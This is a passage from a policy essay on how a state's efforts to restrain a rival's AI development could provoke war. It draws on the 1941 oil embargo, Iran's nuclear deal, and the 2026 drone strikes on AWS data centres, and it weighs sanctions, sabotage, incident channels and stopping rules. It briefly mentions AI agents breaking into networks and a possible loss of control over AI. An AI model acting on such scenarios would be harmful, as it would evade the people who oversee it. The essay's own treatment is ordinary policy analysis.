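The freeze stopped the oil by leaving Japan without dollars to pay for it, and Britain and the Dutch supported the measure. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) puts the loss at 80 percent of Japan's oil requirements. According to CIMSEC, a site on naval affairs, Japan had stockpiled about 54 million barrels, 29 million of them for the navy, and in 1941 it was using more than 32 million a year. At that rate the stockpile would last about 20 months. The navy's chief of staff told the emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war, and the head of the economic planning board expected the country to collapse within two years. Japan used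 another 2.7 million barrels during each month of talks, so the longer it negotiated, the weaker its position would be if the talks failed.

American officials expected the pressure to work. In ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart describes a consensus in the State Department that Japan would never risk a war that would ruin it. War did ruin Japan, as Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, had warned. But Japan's leaders were comparing war with losing their empire. Washington had frozen Japan's assets over Indochina, but would restore trade only if Japan left China as well. Record thinks no Japanese leader could have accepted that then.

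Historians disagree about how far the embargo caused the war, and about whether Roosevelt intended an embargo. Lehmann (2009) finds that it was deliberate and grew out of a policy of keeping Japan dependent on American oil, which dated back to the years after the First World War. Robert Butow writes in Prologue Magazine that Roosevelt was ready to be conciliatory in the Pacific and had spent months resisting advisers who wanted harsher measures. Others think Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, and that State Department officials under Dean Acheson made the embargo total by refusing to release the money Japan needed to pay for it.

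Record blames Japanese aggression for the war but thinks the embargo provoked Japan instead of deterring it. The dates support both claims. Japan accepted the risk of war more than three weeks before the freeze, so the embargo did not create its ambitions. But the embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline and strengthened the officers who said that waiting meant defeat. Acheson's officials may also have made the embargo total without Roosevelt intending it. If so, a government that restrains foreign AI should worry that its own licensing offices could go further than its leaders intend while those leaders are busy.

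### Iran's nuclear programme

Outside powers tried nearly every non-military measure to restrain Iran's nuclear program, and for a time they succeeded. Sanctions helped bring Iran to negotiate, and sabotage had slowed its enrichment, but the 2015 deal did most to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Under the deal, Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad.

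| Period | State of the programme | American estimate of breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | About 19,000 centrifuges and a growing stock of enriched uranium | Two to three months |
| From January 2016 | About 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, under inspection | About a year |
| July 2024 | Enrichment to 60 percent, less inspection | One or two weeks |

President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent after the Natanz explosion in April 2021. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough by the inspectors' measure for around ten weapons if enriched further.

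Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors, who in late 2025 could not say where all of its uranium was. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel struck Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

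Opponents of the deal say it only postponed the problem, because its main limits were due to expire over ten to fifteen years and it did not cover missiles. Its supporters answer that Iran complied and lost the benefits anyway, which taught it and others that compliance does not bring lasting relief. The deal's collapse was only one cause of the attacks. By 2025 Israel had also badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences, which made an attack easier. Still, each step after 2018 reduced the time available for measures milder than force. Governments determined to prevent a bomb can try diplomacy and new sanctions when the breakout time is a year, but they have little option but force when it is two weeks.

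### Data centres as targets

Iran answered the strikes of February 2026 with drones and missiles against Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). On 1 March the attacks damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services. Amazon said drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near one in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Banks, payment services and delivery companies lost service.

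Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* quotes the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, calling the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size. It also reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

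The attacks were part of a war that had already begun for other reasons, so they are not evidence that AI restraint leads to war. They do show that an enemy may now consider data centres worth attacking. The laws of war allow attacks on objects that make an effective contribution to military action, and a data centre that serves an army may qualify even if most of its customers are civilian.

Policies of restraint tie AI companies more closely to their government. When a government decides which foreigners may use a laboratory's models, uses its intelligence services to protect the laboratory's secrets, and treats the laboratory's lead as a national interest, other states have good reason to treat the laboratory as part of that government. The laboratory's staff and buildings then become targets for espionage and sabotage in peacetime and for drone attacks in a war.

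### How far the comparisons apply to AI

An embargo on AI chips puts less pressure on the target state to act by a deadline than the 1941 oil embargo put on Japan. Japan was using up its oil reserves, but chips keep working after the supply stops, so the target state falls behind without its economy halting on a foreseeable date. China has also turned down some of the chips it could buy, which Japan never did with oil. However, if Chinese leaders came to believe that an American superintelligence was about to appear, that belief could create a deadline as pressing as Japan's.

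Japan could also hope to solve its problem by conquest, but a country that seized TSMC's factories in Taiwan probably couldn't make chips there, because the factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers. Export controls may still make a war over Taiwan more likely, because China has less to lose from a halt in production if it already can't buy TSMC's best chips, and the halt would deprive its rivals of them. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to add to existing tensions over the island and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

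Nuclear weapons are the most important difference. Neither Japan nor Iran had any, but China and the United States both do, and each knows that a war could destroy it. In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, Fearon argues that AGI would not change this. A state trying to disarm a nuclear rival in a single strike would face decoys, unpredictable movements and alternative ways of delivering a bomb, and it could never test its plan in practice. Karl Mueller of RAND replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so they might strike to prevent an advantage that AGI could never have given their rival.

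Rendall and colleagues find several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war over AI. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over apparently harmless research. But they point out that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a government is most likely to take a similar risk if it can see that the other side's AI systems are rapidly improving themselves.

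Inspectors could also weigh Iran's uranium, so all sides argued about the same number. Without such a figure for a rival's AI, a frightened government may assume the worst.

### Rehearsing how to stop a Chinese AGI

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, published the CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI*. It recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes considers infiltration and cyberattacks among the options for a state that has fallen behind, and says they "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He lists missiles and bombs as the last option and, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, calls it the most dangerous and the most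 likely to cause escalation.

Stokes worries that China could get AGI before the United States. He lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could affect the balance of power, but he also wants Washington to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first, whereas a government that feared extinction would not want a second copy. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the main goal of Chinese AI, and he does not claim that China is racing. He recommends diplomatic channels with China as well as preparations against it.

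The headlines left out most of these qualifications, and so did the reply from Beijing. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called talk of striking civilian data centres "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed to the think tank's ties to former officials and warned that its ideas could become government policy. It also presented the study as part of a shift in American efforts to contain Chinese technology, from writing rules to "fantasies of force".

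In this example of guessing about motives, the newspaper treated an exercise proposed by a private researcher as evidence of Washington's intentions. Chinese readers could easily connect the exercise with chip controls that officials had justified on other grounds. But the newspaper had its own reasons to make the study sound like official policy, so its editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

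Planning for a crisis is still sensible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND already runs on the arrival of AGI. Participants discuss what an invented emergency means, led by someone playing the national security adviser. A government that wanted to avoid war could use the same method to practise recognising a false alarm, lifting sanctions after the target complies, or answering a Chinese warning about an American laboratory. If its officials rehearse only attacks, they will have no other response ready when they are short of time.

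### Making restraint less threatening

A restraining state gives the clearest evidence of its motive by accepting the same limits itself. Patell and Guest suggest that a state that keeps its lead could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its models' behaviour, require several officials to approve sensitive uses, or change its laws on who can start a war. They put more weight on "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it very difficult or impossible to use AI to threaten another state's survival. But the most effective of these guarantees depend on technology that does not exist yet, and Patell and Guest concede that it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain of an American breakthrough.

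The restraining state also needs to publish what the target must do to have each measure lifted. The United States demanded much more of Japan than reversing the act that had prompted the freeze. In its last note before the war, it asked Japan to leave China without making clear whether that included Manchuria, which Japan had occupied since 1931. A government restricting AI chips could instead say it will restore a stated amount of rented computing power within 30 days of inspectors confirming a halt at named sites.

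Iran's experience shows that publishing the conditions for relief is not enough if the next government can ignore them. Congress could write the relief into law, or several countries could control the measures jointly so that no single country could restore them. Neither method is foolproof. A legislature can repeal its own laws, for example. The target state will reasonably ask for some benefit early, before it has given up everything it can bargain with.

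Incident channels deal with accidents and false alarms. If AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the American government had sent them. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could carry a warning and technical evidence, such as logs, within hours.

Governments often close communication channels when relations worsen. China suspended several military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and restored them only after a summit in November 2023. An AI incident channel should therefore be separate from trade talks, and both sides should promise not to suspend it as punishment. The restraining state could set an example by reporting accidents at its own laboratories first.

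### Which measures to use first

If the restraining state might be wrong about the danger or about the target's plans, it should begin with steps it can take back. A measure may be easy to repeal and still have lasting effects:

| Measure | How quickly a government can withdraw it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing evidence, setting up an incident channel | At once | Some useful knowledge in foreign hands |
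| Renewable pause at home | Within weeks | Any ground a rival gained in the meantime |
| Licences for rented computing, limits on government purchases | Within days or weeks | Customers who have found other suppliers |
| Broad bans on chips and chipmaking tools, secondary sanctions | Within months, if the legislature agrees | Substitute industries, and anger among allies |
| Sabotage that destroys nothing | Never, once it has delayed the target's work | Fear of further attacks, and possible revenge |

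Trying milder measures first conflicts with the need for speed. Controls on chipmaking tools take years to have much effect, so a government that waits for milder measures to fail may act too late. Hufbauer also advises imposing severe sanctions at once. The government can reduce this problem by passing the laws and preparing the lists early, while applying only the measures it needs now. It could also adopt slow-acting measures early, with a short expiry date. But the target state will see these preparations and may make its own.

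Sabotage ranks last for a government that wants to avoid war because the government can't restore the time the target has lost, it can't explain its motive without admitting the act, and the target may blame the wrong country. A government that takes the extinction argument seriously may still keep the option, but it should at least offer mutual limits first, because nobody will believe an offer made after the attack is discovered.

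### When to stop

Restrictions tend to grow. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes from CoCom's history that control lists expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. The Soviet Union obtained important technologies despite the controls. Officials who enforce restrictions can usually find another loophole to close, so before imposing any restrictions, the government needs a rule for when to stop adding them.

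The rule can use the earlier comparison between extinction risk and the risk of war. Suppose a government expects export controls to cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point and judges a war to be a tenth as bad as extinction. It can then accept up to 10 points of added war risk. A year later, the target state has found substitutes, and analysts now think keeping the controls would cut the extinction risk by only a third of a point and add 5 points to the risk of war. The acceptable limit has fallen to about 3.3 points, so the government should lift the controls or exchange them for a concession, regardless of the effort it has already put into them. It should also check that lifting them would reduce the risk of war, because the target state may continue a crash programme it has already begun.

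Since these estimates are soft, the government should also name some events in advance that would make it halt and review the policy:

- The target state places its leading laboratories under military command or begins a crash programme.
- It moves forces in ways that threaten Taiwan or another part of the chip supply chain.
- Allies whose cooperation the controls need begin to leave.
- The restraining state's own laboratories keep racing, so the delay buys no safety.

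Each measure should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless officials who did not design it find that it is still worth its risks. If measures instead stayed in place until someone proved they had failed, a failed measure could continue because secret AI work is hard to detect.

A stopping rule has a serious drawback, because a target state that knows the rule can exploit it. If troop movements near Taiwan reliably brought relief from sanctions, Beijing would have a reason to move troops. To reduce this incentive, the restraining state can publish the conditions under which compliance ends a measure but keep secret how much risk of war it will accept. It can also respond to a threat by halting new measures while keeping existing ones in place. Neither step removes the problem, but a government with no limit would have to keep escalating until the other side gave in or fought.

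### Living with a rival's AI

Some strategists would avoid these dangers by not trying to stop the rival. Under Michael Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would back its promise with transparency and restraint in how it uses new capabilities. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep up with its rivals, and make its power grids, networks and data centres much harder to disrupt.

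This depends on Mazarr's forecast of how superintelligence will arrive. He expects many small steps, with great progress in some fields and little in others, and years before discoveries turn into weapons or wealth. No country would then gain total control at a single moment, so neither side would have to strike before it was too late. He also believes that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. If he is right, coercion would raise the risk of war to prevent something unlikely.

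The Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026 has a similar purpose. They draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and they prefer keeping American options open to betting on one course of events. Mueller's earlier chapter for Perry World House described three ways a state can avert an attack on its AI projects: protect them so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival so that the rival has less reason to attack. He noted that threats of retaliation are much less effective against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. That is a good reason to rely on protection and reassurance.

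People who fear extinction reply that neither plan prevents a loss of control over AI. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis of the AI race "drastically incomplete" if it ignores this possibility. Mazarr does consider it. He expects AI systems to cause serious harm on their own, and his programme of resilience includes work on controlling them. But he treats these harms as separate events that a well-prepared society can survive and learn from. Such preparation would help little if society did not survive the first complete loss of control. Frelinger and Mueller say that their strategy does not restrict the pace of progress towards AGI, so it leaves the world exposed to any dangers that progress creates.

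The disagreement is again about whether small failures will give enough warning before a fatal one. A government that expects enough warning can adopt either plan and avoid the dangers of coercion. A government that doubts this can still adopt many of their measures while it negotiates limits, including the promise not to attack, better intelligence and stronger power grids. But it could not adopt Mazarr's proposal to hide and disperse parts of the United States' AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it in one attack, because foreign inspectors cannot verify a halt at data centres they cannot find.
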